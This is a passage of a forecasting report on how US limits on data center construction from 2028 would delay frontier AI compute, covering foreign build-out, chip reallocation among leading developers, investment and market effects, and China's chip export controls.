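So far the slowdown has been mild at most, and chip sales have grown steadily since 2024. Nvidia expects about 75% growth in its 2028 fiscal year, which mostly covers 2027. Because compute per dollar doubles about every two and a half years, that implies Nvidia will sell roughly 2.3 times as much new compute as the year before. Customers are also committing money well before they know the returns. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's compute between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses it.

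If growth does slow, a US construction limit could matter less. The longest waits in Epoch AI's list are for chip factories. If a shortage of factories causes the slowdown, there will be more spare data center sites, and blocking one will cause less delay.

Slower planned growth also shortens the delay when construction is limited to a fixed amount. Suppose the world kept adding compute at its current rate for two years. If annual additions had been planned to grow 2.5-fold a year, the world's total compute would end up about 14 months behind plan. If longer waits had already reduced that planned growth to 1.5-fold a year, it would end up about nine months behind.

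If restrictions instead block the same percentage of additions every year, slower growth makes the delay longer. With additions growing 1.5-fold a year, an 18% cut would delay compute by almost six months, more than twice the delay at 2.5-fold growth, because the world would take longer to grow by the missing amount. But each month would also bring less progress, so a longer delay doesn't necessarily mean a larger loss of capability.

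## How quickly could other countries host the missing capacity?

The last unknown in the formula for lost compute is leakage, the share of blocked US compute that companies install abroad instead. Other countries could probably replace very little of a 50% US cut in its first year and about a third of it over five years. A new site takes about two years or more to open almost anywhere, and other countries plan to build far less than the United States.

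### The gap in gigawatts

Halving US data center additions would displace about 31 of the 62 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expects the US to add in 2028. If planned additions stayed at the 2028 level through 2030, a cautious assumption, the total displaced would reach 93 gigawatts by the end of that year.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, projects that the world's AI data center capacity will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 gigawatts by 2031. In 2031, the US has a bit under 70% of the total, China 15%, Europe just over 5% and all other countries about 11%. Europe's share peaks at 8% in 2028. For Europe, the forecast adds up existing and announced AI data centers of at least 10 megawatts and assumes that companies will build most of the announced ones.

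The table compares these plans with the capacity a US cut starting in 2028 would displace. The foreign figures are rough interpolations from the forecast's growth rates.

| | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, total AI capacity | about 12 GW | about 18 GW |
| Other countries except the US and China, total AI capacity | about 15 GW | about 33 GW |
| US capacity displaced so far by a half cut | 31 GW | 93 GW |
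| US capacity displaced so far by a full cut | 62 GW | 187 GW |

The foreign sites in the table are already part of the world's planned additions, so they don't replace any blocked US sites. Only capacity beyond these plans counts as leakage. The forecast implies that Europe and the other countries will together add about 57 gigawatts over five years, or 11 a year. They would have to build almost four times as fast to absorb all the capacity a half cut displaces, and more than six times as fast for a full cut.

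Much of the planned foreign capacity is in a few very large projects. Europe 2031 lists these announcements of a gigawatt or more:

| Country | Announced large projects |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | 5 GW |
| India | 5 GW |
| South Korea | 4 GW |
| Canada | 3.6 GW |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 GW |
| Brazil | 2.5 GW |

Together these come to almost 24 gigawatts, less than a 50% cut would displace in 2028 alone. Malaysia, Japan and Australia also have plans for sites of several hundred megawatts each. *If America Doesn't Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?* (Barnes, 2026) suggests Latin America as a destination for companies facing opposition at home, and Brazil's projects are the main evidence for such a shift.

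Even a major foreign investment, such as Google's in Finland, is small by comparison. Google will spend €13 billion on four sites there in 2027 and 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google will invest €13bn in four Finnish data centre sites*). It also has a 22-year agreement to buy nuclear power and is backing 629 megawatts of new wind capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center tracker estimates that a gigawatt costs about $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for construction. If Google's €13 billion includes the chips, it would pay for about 0.4 gigawatts. If it covers only buildings and power equipment, it would pay for a little over one gigawatt.

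### Why builders care most about speed

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) is the most detailed study of where companies would go, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. It models the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries. It estimates the site's lifetime value as twelve years of revenue minus costs, plus the value of the business at the end.

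In the model, a typical US site is worth about $10 billion, and opening it a year late costs $543 million. The calculation discounts future money by about 6% a year, so receiving the same $10 billion a year later makes it worth a little under $600 million less. That is close to the model's result. Other setbacks cost less:

| Change to a 100 MW US site | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | $877 million |
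| Opening one year late | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

Cheap electricity doesn't help a country much because electricity costs less than 5% of revenue under the model's main assumptions. Cheap land or labor doesn't help much either, because chips and other computing equipment make up most of the construction budget and cost about the same everywhere.

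Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the time from project approval to the first running chips is 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These estimates leave out early land and planning work. In the model, a site takes another year to reach full capacity. The researchers have only moderate-to-low confidence in the figures outside the United States because they found few comparable projects.

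Of the ten countries, the UAE ranks first in value, the United States second and Germany last. If US projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India, so these four are the most likely destinations in a long slowdown.

The model probably understates how much a frontier developer would pay to avoid a delay. It values compute at rental prices and assumes that revenue is the same in every country. A developer that gets its chips late also releases its next AI model late and may lose customers to rivals. The researchers discuss this cost but don't include it in the $543 million.

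### When moving abroad beats waiting

The same timelines suggest that a short pause would cause almost no leakage. Suppose a company expects to open a Texas site in 12 months, and the state stops issuing permits for seven months, as it might in 2027. The site would open in 19 months at worst. Starting over in the UAE would take at least 22 months, and the company would lose what it had spent in Texas. The company would do better to wait, and moving to another US state may be better still.

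A company has reason to build abroad if it expects a pause to last two years or more, but it can't know in advance how long the pause will last. A governor may promise a temporary pause and then renew it. By the time companies conclude that the restrictions are permanent, they have lost a year or more that they could have spent building abroad.

Builders have some warning, since new state restrictions would mostly affect sites due in 2028. In the fastest countries, a company that started a foreign project in early 2027 could open it in early 2029, about a year after the US shortfall begins. The site would then take most of another year to fill. A national moratorium would give less notice, because it would stop half-built sites immediately.

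### The Gulf after the war in Iran

The Gulf states seem the obvious place for blocked American projects because they have money and energy, and their governments can direct state-owned utilities to serve AI sites first. Before the Iran war began at the end of February 2026, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE were aiming for 8 to 10 gigawatts across announced projects, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*.

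Chip supply agreements may make the UAE's expansion slower than those plans suggest. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, describes a May 2025 agreement for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that 100,000 chips of the GB200 generation use a little over 200 megawatts, so 500,000 would use about one gigawatt. At that rate the campus would take around five years to fill, although newer chips would fill it sooner because each uses more power.

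The war made the Gulf riskier for data centers. Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March and damaged another in Bahrain. It also threatened Stargate UAE, the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus, which is being built for OpenAI. By one estimate, the price of $100 million of war insurance in the Gulf rose 19-fold to $5 million.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues tested two war scenarios. In the milder one, construction takes six months longer, and a UAE site is worth 1.7% less than an undelayed US site. In the prolonged one, construction takes a year longer, insurance costs more, and the UAE site is worth 7.8% less. A one-year delay lowers a US site's value by about 5.5%, so the UAE site would still be worth more than a delayed US site in the milder scenario, but not in the prolonged one.

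In *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (April 2026), Epoch AI doubts that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centers, even without the war. The region has about 2% of the world's GDP, a small workforce and a limited electricity supply. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put Gulf generation in 2023 at just over 800 terawatt-hours, compared with 4,300 in the United States. The capacity displaced in one year by a 50% cut would use about 190 terawatt-hours a year if it ran at 70% of its maximum, or nearly a quarter of the Gulf's 2023 generation.

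Epoch AI considers the loss of Gulf investment a bigger risk than the loss of Gulf sites. Gulf investors had reportedly committed up to $300 billion to AI, and a long war would reduce the oil income that funds those commitments. But the investment amounts to tens of billions of dollars a year, while total AI capital spending may soon exceed $1 trillion. The war could therefore slow some developers' fundraising without stopping the buildout.

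The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* is more optimistic. It argues that the basic case for building in the Gulf survived the war and that governments there consider AI too important to give up. Under either view, the Gulf could finish what it has announced, but taking on a large share of the American buildout as well would require much more power and many more workers than the region has.

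### Power grids and politics elsewhere

Finland and Canada offer cheap power and cool weather without the Gulf's security problems, but the capacity they can host is limited. Even Finland, which has spare wind power and a fast permit process, has transmission bottlenecks. In India, transmission lines between states typically take 30 to 36 months to build, not counting delays from land disputes, and one American company took six years to start operating a 100-megawatt site in Mumbai after buying the land. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also found that some British power projects have waited ten years or more for a grid connection.

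In the United States, data centers that generated their own power opened about 12 months sooner on average than those that waited for the grid. But large gas turbines take two to three years or more to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, is sold out through 2028. A US construction halt would free up turbines, transformers and construction crews that foreign projects could use.

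The war also raised natural gas prices in Europe and Asia by about 70%, but not in the United States, which produces more gas than it uses. Epoch AI expects existing data centers to keep running, but thinks a 10 to 20% rise in total costs could be enough to cancel some planned ones.

Voters in other countries may object to data centers too. Singapore stopped approving new ones for several years, and companies that moved tens of gigawatts into a few small countries would face the same complaints about power bills as in Ohio or Georgia. Government programs to attract sites can also be slow. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its AI "gigafactories" in June 2025, but no construction had begun a year later.

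Europe could host more with a determined effort. Europe 2031 also describes a scenario in which Europe triples its share of world AI compute to 15% by 2031, or about 55 gigawatts instead of 21. The extra 35 gigawatts could host a little over a fifth of the capacity that a 50% cut would displace over five years. But most of it would open only in 2030 or 2031, even if European governments had decided to build it in 2026.

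### Trump's threat to tax data centers abroad

The US government may also try to stop companies from building abroad. On November 20, 2026, President Trump said at a White House news conference that American companies building data centers in other countries would face "a tremendous tax". He hadn't told his own officials, according to *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026), and he didn't explain how the tax would work, which companies would pay it or when it would start. He said his administration would not allow a project in Finland to go ahead. On November 22, a Reuters story in the Express Tribune, *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* (2026), still described the tax as a proposal.

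In September, Trump had already objected to Google's Finnish investment, writing on social media that Google wanted to build there because US permits seemed too difficult to get, according to ServerNews' *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026). If he was right about Google's motive, some leakage had begun before the midterm elections. The nuclear and wind deals suggest that Google also chose Finland for its electricity.

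Trump wants the data centers built in the United States. *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026) reports that he urged communities to charge developers rather than turn them away. He also praised an energy permitting bill that the Senate had passed the day before. The bill now goes to the House. If it becomes law, faster US power projects would reduce the incentive to build abroad.

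A new tax would probably need the approval of the incoming Democratic Congress. The administration could act faster by refusing export licenses for AI chips, which would also affect foreign projects more directly. Even a short-lived tax or license refusal could matter, because Trump will be in office for the two years in which companies would have to start foreign projects for them to open by 2030.

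In the Carnegie model, a UAE site was worth about 3.5% more than a US one before the war. If the US site opened a year late, the gap would grow to about 9%, or $900 million for 100 megawatts. A tax of that size would make waiting in the United States the better choice. If a company had no prospect of a US site, the tax would have to be much larger to stop it from building abroad, because its only alternative would be not building.

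### Whether foreign sites are as useful to frontier developers

Frontier training favors very large sites, and nearly all of them are in the United States. According to Epoch AI, the five largest AI data centers in late November 2026 were all American, led by SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis with 1,246 megawatts of power for computing equipment. The largest foreign site that Epoch AI named this fall was DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, with 473 megawatts. Epoch AI's tracker covers only about 46% of the world's AI compute, and most of the sites in it are American. But it includes smaller sites abroad than in the United States, so it probably would not miss a foreign campus as large as Colossus 2.

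Several announced foreign projects would reach a gigawatt or more, the scale of the leading American sites in 2026. If they open in 2029 or 2030, that scale will still be large but no longer a record. Phillips-Robins and colleagues make the same point about planned sites in France and Australia.

Developers could try to train one model across several smaller sites. Chips regularly share the changes each has calculated during a training run, so the sites would need very fast links, and long distances add delay. Experiments, which take up most research compute, are easier to spread out because each one can run at a single site, so foreign sites could still do most kinds of research. Serving users from abroad is easier still. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that the time a request takes to travel isn't significant for most AI use today.

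Security is a harder problem. Anyone who steals a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run the model, and every data center that serves the model needs a copy. Egan recommends keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, and supplying less advanced compute to other partners. She names Australia and the United Kingdom as candidates for frontier work. Speed and trust conflict here, since the UAE is the fastest place to build and the United Kingdom takes a year longer. Canada and Finland come closest to offering both speed and trust.

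Laws may also make capacity abroad harder to use. Copyright rules make frontier training difficult in some countries, and privacy laws in others require companies to process data locally. A chip abroad is therefore somewhat less useful to a frontier developer than the same chip in Texas, though probably not much less useful for experiments or serving users.

### Low, middle and high estimates

The estimates below give the share of blocked US compute that companies have installed abroad by the end of the period, counting all compute blocked since the cut began. They apply to a 50% cut that begins in 2028 and displaces 31 gigawatts a year, and they treat a gigawatt abroad as equal to a gigawatt in the United States.

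| | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| Middle | 5% | 20% | 35% |
| High | 15% | 40% | 65% |

The middle case assumes that Europe and the other countries outside China roughly double what they planned to add over five years. They would host an extra 1.5 gigawatts in the first year, mostly by filling spare room at sites already under construction, and then 5, 11, 17 and 22 gigawatts over the next four. By the fifth year they would be adding about 33 gigawatts annually, a little less than SemiAnalysis expects the US to add in 2027. That is fast, but the US will have built at a similar pace, and American companies would bring money and experience.

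In the low case, companies wait because they expect the restrictions to end, or Washington taxes foreign sites heavily or withholds chips. After the first year, other countries then host only about three extra gigawatts a year. The high case requires almost everything to go right. Builders would have to start abroad in early 2027, before they knew how long the US restrictions would last, and host governments would have to approve the sites quickly. From the fourth year, companies would build abroad all the capacity the US blocked.

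A full cut would displace twice as much capacity, but foreign builders couldn't work twice as fast. If the equipment and workers freed by the US halt let them build 25% more than in the middle case, leakage would be about 3% after one year, 12% after three and 23% after five. The export ban in the Moratorium Act could push all three figures close to zero.

For the mild cut, other countries could in principle host the missing 4 gigawatts, which is about a third of the capacity they plan to add each year. But most of the delays behind the cut are temporary, and companies would usually wait or move to another state rather than build abroad.

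The estimates are most sensitive to how fast US data center capacity would have grown. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI data centers will use more than 100 gigawatts by 2030, while the Europe 2031 forecast implies about 300 gigawatts. If the US buildout is much smaller than SemiAnalysis expects, the same foreign projects would replace a larger share of it, and leakage would be closer to the high case. If US plans keep growing after 2028, as they have every year so far, leakage would be lower than the table shows.

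## Could developers and investors move chips and money to the frontier?

Foreign sites would replace only part of the compute lost to a deep US cut, and most would open years after the cut began. Frontier developers could respond faster by taking over chips that other companies use today and by serving fewer customers to keep compute for research. These moves could easily cover a mild cut. Under a 50% cut, developers would run out of chips to take over in about a year, and would then have to give up a lot of revenue to keep research on schedule.

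### How much compute the leaders don't use

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20%.

Epoch AI later estimated that the five companies had under a third of all the compute sold by then. But chips take months to start working after a sale, so the five had a larger share of the compute in operation.

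| World compute at the end of 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic | All five developers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million sold | 15% | 31% |
| 16 million running, if installation takes three months | 18% | 38% |
| 12 million running, if installation takes six months | 24% | 51% |

The figures for individual companies are rough. Google DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know exactly how Google divides its chips among its AI lab, cloud customers and other products.

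Other companies use the remaining chips to run smaller developers' models, to choose posts and ads on social media, and to build AI for images, biology and robotics.

### How long the spare capacity would last

OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports the same growth in Anthropic's spending on compute. If both keep growing faster than the world total, their share will rise until they run out of chips to take over. A simple formula gives the time left:

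**years left = ln(maximum share ÷ current share) ÷ ln(developers' growth ÷ world growth)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and growth is the multiple by which compute rises in a year. Suppose the two companies start with 20% of world compute, and their compute keeps quadrupling each year while world compute triples. Their share then rises by a third each year and reaches 80%, four times its starting level, after ln(4) ÷ ln(4/3), or about 4.8 years.

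| World compute growth per year | Years from 20% to 80% | Years from 20% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 2.5-fold | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 1.5-fold | 1.4 | 0.9 |

World compute tripled in 2025, and chip sales have recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. The 1.5-fold row roughly matches the first year of a full US halt, when world compute would grow about 1.4-fold.

A maximum of 80% is generous, and the 50% column is more realistic. China has about 10% of the world's compute, and American developers are unlikely to get much of it. Meta owned roughly another 10%. Google owned a quarter and kept about half of that for its own AI lab and products. That leaves 68%, and other companies have long contracts for much of it.

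One company acting alone would have more room to grow. If it started with 10% of the world's compute, and world compute grew 2.5-fold a year, it could grow its own compute fourfold a year for 3.4 years before reaching 50%. But its closest rival would be bidding for the same chips.

The leaders expect to use this spare capacity even without a US slowdown, so only part of it can make up for blocked sites. Two years of fourfold annual growth would bring the two companies' share of world compute to 36% by the end of 2027 if the world total triples each year, or 51% if it grows 2.5-fold. Most new state restrictions would take effect just after that. The table below shows the share the companies would need in order to grow fourfold again in 2028. It assumes that world compute would have grown 2.5-fold that year without a slowdown and that no blocked compute moves abroad.

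| US cut in 2028 | Share needed, starting from 36% | Share needed, starting from 51% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 82% |
| Mild (6%) | 58% | 84% |
| Half (50%) | 73% | 104% |
| Full (100%) | 100% | 144% |

The mild cut barely changes the share of the world's compute that the two companies need. With a half cut, they could stay on plan for a year only if they started from the lower share and then took over almost three-quarters of the world's compute. Starting from 51%, they would need more than the 80% maximum even with no cut.

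Once the leading developers have no more chips to take over, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's, and a US cut would reduce their compute by the same proportion as the world's. Their compute would still grow, because chips keep improving and even a flat budget adds chips every year. But Epoch AI calculates that maintaining fourfold growth would then require world spending on AI to more than double annually.

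### Renting from rivals and outbidding other users

Anthropic has shown how quickly a leading developer can take over compute. It had planned for tenfold growth, but in the first quarter of 2026 its revenue and usage grew at a rate of 80-fold a year, and it limited customers' use of its models. In May it rented all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has more than 300 megawatts of power and 220,000 GPUs. The capacity was to be ready within the month, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

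Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter as much compute as Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of the newer Colossus 2, more than it spent on compute in all of 2025. The deal moved chips from the smallest of the five leading developers to one of the strongest, without adding any to the world's total.

The site is less useful for frontier research than its size suggests. Its mix of chip types made it inefficient for training, so Anthropic uses it to serve customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. That still helps research if it frees Anthropic's better chips for training. The lease also carries an unusual risk because Elon Musk reserved the right to take the compute back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, in a statement quoted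 by Willison (2026) in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*.

A developer can also outbid other renters, but a bidding war reduces how much compute its money buys. Epoch AI reports that rental prices per GPU-hour rose about 30% in early 2026 and thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause. After a 30% increase, the same budget rents 23% fewer chips.

Some chip users would be hard to outbid. Meta uses AI to recommend posts and videos, and Epoch AI thinks the gains from scaling up that AI could easily reach tens of billions of dollars a year, so Meta would want a very high price for the chips that run it. Google and Meta also compete with the companies that would want to rent their chips. A long shortage would therefore favor a developer like Google DeepMind, whose parent company owns its chips, over OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all of theirs.

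### Serving users or doing research

A developer that splits its compute evenly between research and serving users, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, can protect its research by taking the whole shortage out of the compute that serves users. That compute then falls by twice the percentage it would if the developer cut both uses equally.

Suppose a developer's compute was on course to grow 2.5-fold in a year, and a half cut left it 22% below plan at the end of that year, the same shortfall as the world's. If the developer kept its research compute on plan, its compute for customers would be 43% below plan. That would still be about 40% more than the year before, so the company could keep its existing customers but would have to give up much of its planned growth. In a full cut, keeping research on plan would leave compute for customers 86% below plan, or a third of the previous year's level,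 which no developer could sustain for long.

The lost revenue would be large even in the half cut. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning revenue at a combined rate of $105 billion a year in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. If revenue fell in proportion to the compute available for customers, a 43% shortfall would cost about $45 billion a year at the August rate, close to OpenAI's entire 2026 compute budget of about $50 billion.

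The real loss would probably be smaller. Developers would drop their least profitable uses first and raise prices for the others. They could also serve customers more efficiently. Meta, for example, expects to make its personal agent, Muse, more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. However, demand may grow even faster. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. High demand makes it easier to raise prices, but it also means developers give up more revenue for each chip they keep for research.

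Through the investment loop, lost revenue would also reduce the next year's spending on chips unless outside investors covered the gap.

MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, expect developers to move compute from training to serving users. They argue that existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses, and that OpenAI and Anthropic overspend on training mainly because each fears the other will get ahead. Scarcer compute would make training more expensive and a rival's breakthrough less likely, so both companies could safely spend less on training. If they are right, the slowdown would delay frontier AI by more than the compute shortage alone would.

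OpenAI's recent history fits their prediction to some extent, since research took a larger share of its compute in 2024 than in 2025. But that shift came during a sales boom, when the company could expand the compute it used for both research and serving customers. Recent revenue growth also suggests that new models are worth training. You and Bye think the surge in 2026 may have come from coding agents passing a threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5. If each step in capability brings in new customers, a developer that stopped training would lose them to a rival. In a shortage, developers would therefore probably cut both research and serving customers, but cut serving more.

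### What blocked projects would do to spending

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to invest $720 to $740 billion over the full year (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Including SpaceX, the total could reach $828 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Analysts expect the first four companies to invest $1.04 trillion in 2027, according to a note by the investment bank Jefferies, summarized by 金融界 (2026, *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元*).

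SemiAnalysis forecasts 62 gigawatts of new data centers in the United States in 2028, which would cost about $2.4 trillion at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt. That is more than twice what analysts expect the four companies to spend worldwide in 2027. Other companies would pay for some of it, budgets will probably rise again, and some of those gigawatts may be for ordinary data centers, which cost less. Even so, developers could run short of money in 2028 before they run short of sites.

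At the same price, a mild cut would block about $150 billion of projects in 2028 and a half cut about $1.2 trillion. Much of that money isn't cash that companies already have and could spend on something else. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning they invested more than their operations brought in. The four companies' combined free cash flow over the previous 12 months was $62 billion, down 70% from a year earlier. If they couldn't build, they would mostly borrow less.

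Some spending would be hard to cancel. Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion in leases and other obligations that hadn't begun. A company with commitments that large would try hard to find somewhere to put its chips.

Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said the day after the election that every hyperscaler was considering whether to build outside the United States (Oreskovic 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*). But foreign sites would take years to absorb much of the money. The alternatives are not much better:

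- **Chip factories** take years to build, and extra chips are of little use while there is nowhere to run them. Money spent on developing more efficient chips would help more, because companies could install those in existing buildings.
- **Power plants** help sites that are waiting for electricity but not sites that can't get a construction permit.
- **Research staff** can partly replace compute, but they cost too little to absorb much of the money. Ten thousand researchers at $1 million a year each would cost $10 billion, less than 1% of what a half cut would block.
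- **Existing chips** are available immediately, but spending more on them mainly raises rents.

Most of the $1.2 trillion would probably leave AI or never be raised. The part that leading developers spent on taking over compute and hiring researchers would help the frontier most, because it would take effect fastest.

### Why AI shares fell in November 2026

The market had started falling before the election in which voters backed data center limits. The sharp fall in AI shares just after the vote is therefore weak evidence that investors were already withdrawing from AI because of the restrictions.

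| Date | Change in the S&P 500 | News that day |
|---|---|---|
| October 30 | −1.8% | Concern about tech spending and a weak forecast from Intel |
| November 4 | +1.6% | Democrats win both chambers of Congress |
| November 5 | −4.4% | Fear that new governors will pause data centers |
| November 19 | −2.0% | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
| November 20 | −3.7% | Nvidia falls 14% |

Trading on November 4 and 5 supports the view that the election caused the fall. On November 4, shares in Vistra, a power producer, dropped 14%, and shares in Vertiv, which sells data center equipment, dropped 13%, while some of the biggest tech companies rose (Gioino 2026, *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*). This pattern makes sense if investors expected less construction and thought the companies paying for it would save money. On November 5, the selling spread to the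 tech giants, and the tech-heavy Nasdaq index closed more than 10% below its recent high (Stanciuc 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*).

Dan Ives, a usually optimistic tech analyst, estimated that at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centers planned in the US would now be canceled, and that up to 20% could face much longer approval times. He still expected tech companies to invest more than $1 trillion in 2027, but he thought spending growth would peak that year instead of in 2028 or 2029.

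MacCarthy and Klaus blame doubts about investment returns instead. On October 14, almost three weeks before the election, the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Shares in CoreWeave, which has borrowed heavily to build data centers, soon fell 17%. Jefferies found that lenders were charging more to cover the risk of AI projects and becoming less willing to finance them.

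Later events fit this explanation better. By November 11 the market had nearly recovered from the post-election fall, and CoreWeave had gained 24.7% in a day (Choe 2026, *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%*). The market then fell again, with no major new restriction beforehand. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, attributes the second fall to declining confidence, tighter credit and a scandal at Nvidia that led to its chief executive losing his job, though he also mentions the votes for moratoriums. By November 20, Nvidia had lost 47.5% of its value since October 6, compared with 11.6% for the S&P 500.

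The election probably caused most of the fall on November 5, but not the longer decline, part of which has reversed. The S&P 500 ended November down 3.1% (trend.at's *Wall Street setzt Erholung fort*, 2026), and AI shares were still recovering on December 1, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026).

At least one leading developer could still raise money. Anthropic raised $81.34 billion in the largest stock offering ever, on a day when the S&P 500 fell 2% (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI stocks are selling off after Anthropic's record IPO*). That would pay for more than three years of compute at the $6 billion a quarter it was reportedly spending in the spring, though its spending is rising fast. An August case study listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had already concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier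 compute.

### A slowdown caused by investors

Construction bans and cautious investors would both reduce the number of new data centers, but a ban would block US sites while leaving the money available. Leading developers could use that money to rent more of the existing chips, hire researchers or build abroad, and rents would rise because chips would be in short supply.

If investors lose confidence, spending falls everywhere, including on foreign sites, chip factories and staff, so there is no displaced money to move. Chip rents would probably fall too, because startups that lose their funding stop renting. A developer that still had cash could then take over chips cheaply. After its stock offering, Anthropic would be well placed to do that, while companies that depend on debt, like CoreWeave, would be in the worst position.

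A ban and a fall in investment can overlap, which makes the ban's effect easy to overstate. Suppose the world planned to add 100 units of compute in a year, 72 of them in the United States. If investors cut spending by 30% everywhere, the US adds 50 units and other countries add 20. A ban that halves planned US additions would still allow 36 units, so it removes only 14 more. With full funding, it would have removed 36. A milder ban that allows 68 units removes nothing. Under the stricter ban, world additions would be 44 units below plan, but the ban would cause less than a third of that shortfall.

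Forecasters disagree about whether investors will pull back that far. Jefferies strategist Christopher Wood thinks AI capital spending may peak in 2026, or at least pause. Goldman Sachs expected the S&P 500 to rise 17% by the end of 2027, while Capital Economics, a research firm, thought on November 20 that tech shares had further to fall.

If the restrictions scare investors away, the ban also causes some of the loss of funding. Ives's forecast of an earlier peak in spending growth is an example. The quick recovery after November 5 suggests that this effect is small so far, but a national moratorium could make it much larger. Lenders would have to consider whether half-finished buildings would ever earn money, and developers would lose funding when they needed it to outbid other users.

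## How far behind has scarce computing power kept China?

If American developers slowed down for long enough, China would probably take the lead and set the global frontier. Chinese developers have had much less compute than American ones since the United States began restricting chip exports in 2022, so China is the closest thing to an experiment in building advanced AI with few chips. In late 2026, its best models were about three to seven months behind the best publicly available American models.

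Some leading Chinese developers have less than a tenth of an American rival's compute, so such a small gap could mean that compute matters less than the proportional model implies. Chinese developers could also be staying close by using American methods, models and chips, which would improve more slowly in a US slowdown.

### The controls since 2022

According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to only about 220,000 H100s in computing power. In April 2025 the US began requiring licenses for the H20 too. It lifted that restriction in July, but the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports, so Beijing caused part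 of the shortage.

US policy loosened further that winter. According to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the Trump administration announced plans on December 8, 2025 to approve sales of Nvidia's H200, the most powerful AI chip the US had ever agreed to sell to China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption that officials would refuse applications for such chips with case-by-case review.

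The rules were weaker for chips outside China. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to ship advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to another country. BIS repeated this in May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But a Chinese developer could still rent chips owned by a Malaysian or Singaporean cloud company.

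A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 targets these rentals. BIS (2026) describes its purpose as keeping companies from getting around the chip restrictions through remote computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the terms:

- Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to any data center that they know will provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, and linked data centers count as one. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips.
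- Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.
- Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. An American company that moved a blocked project to Malaysia or Brazil could therefore still get chips.

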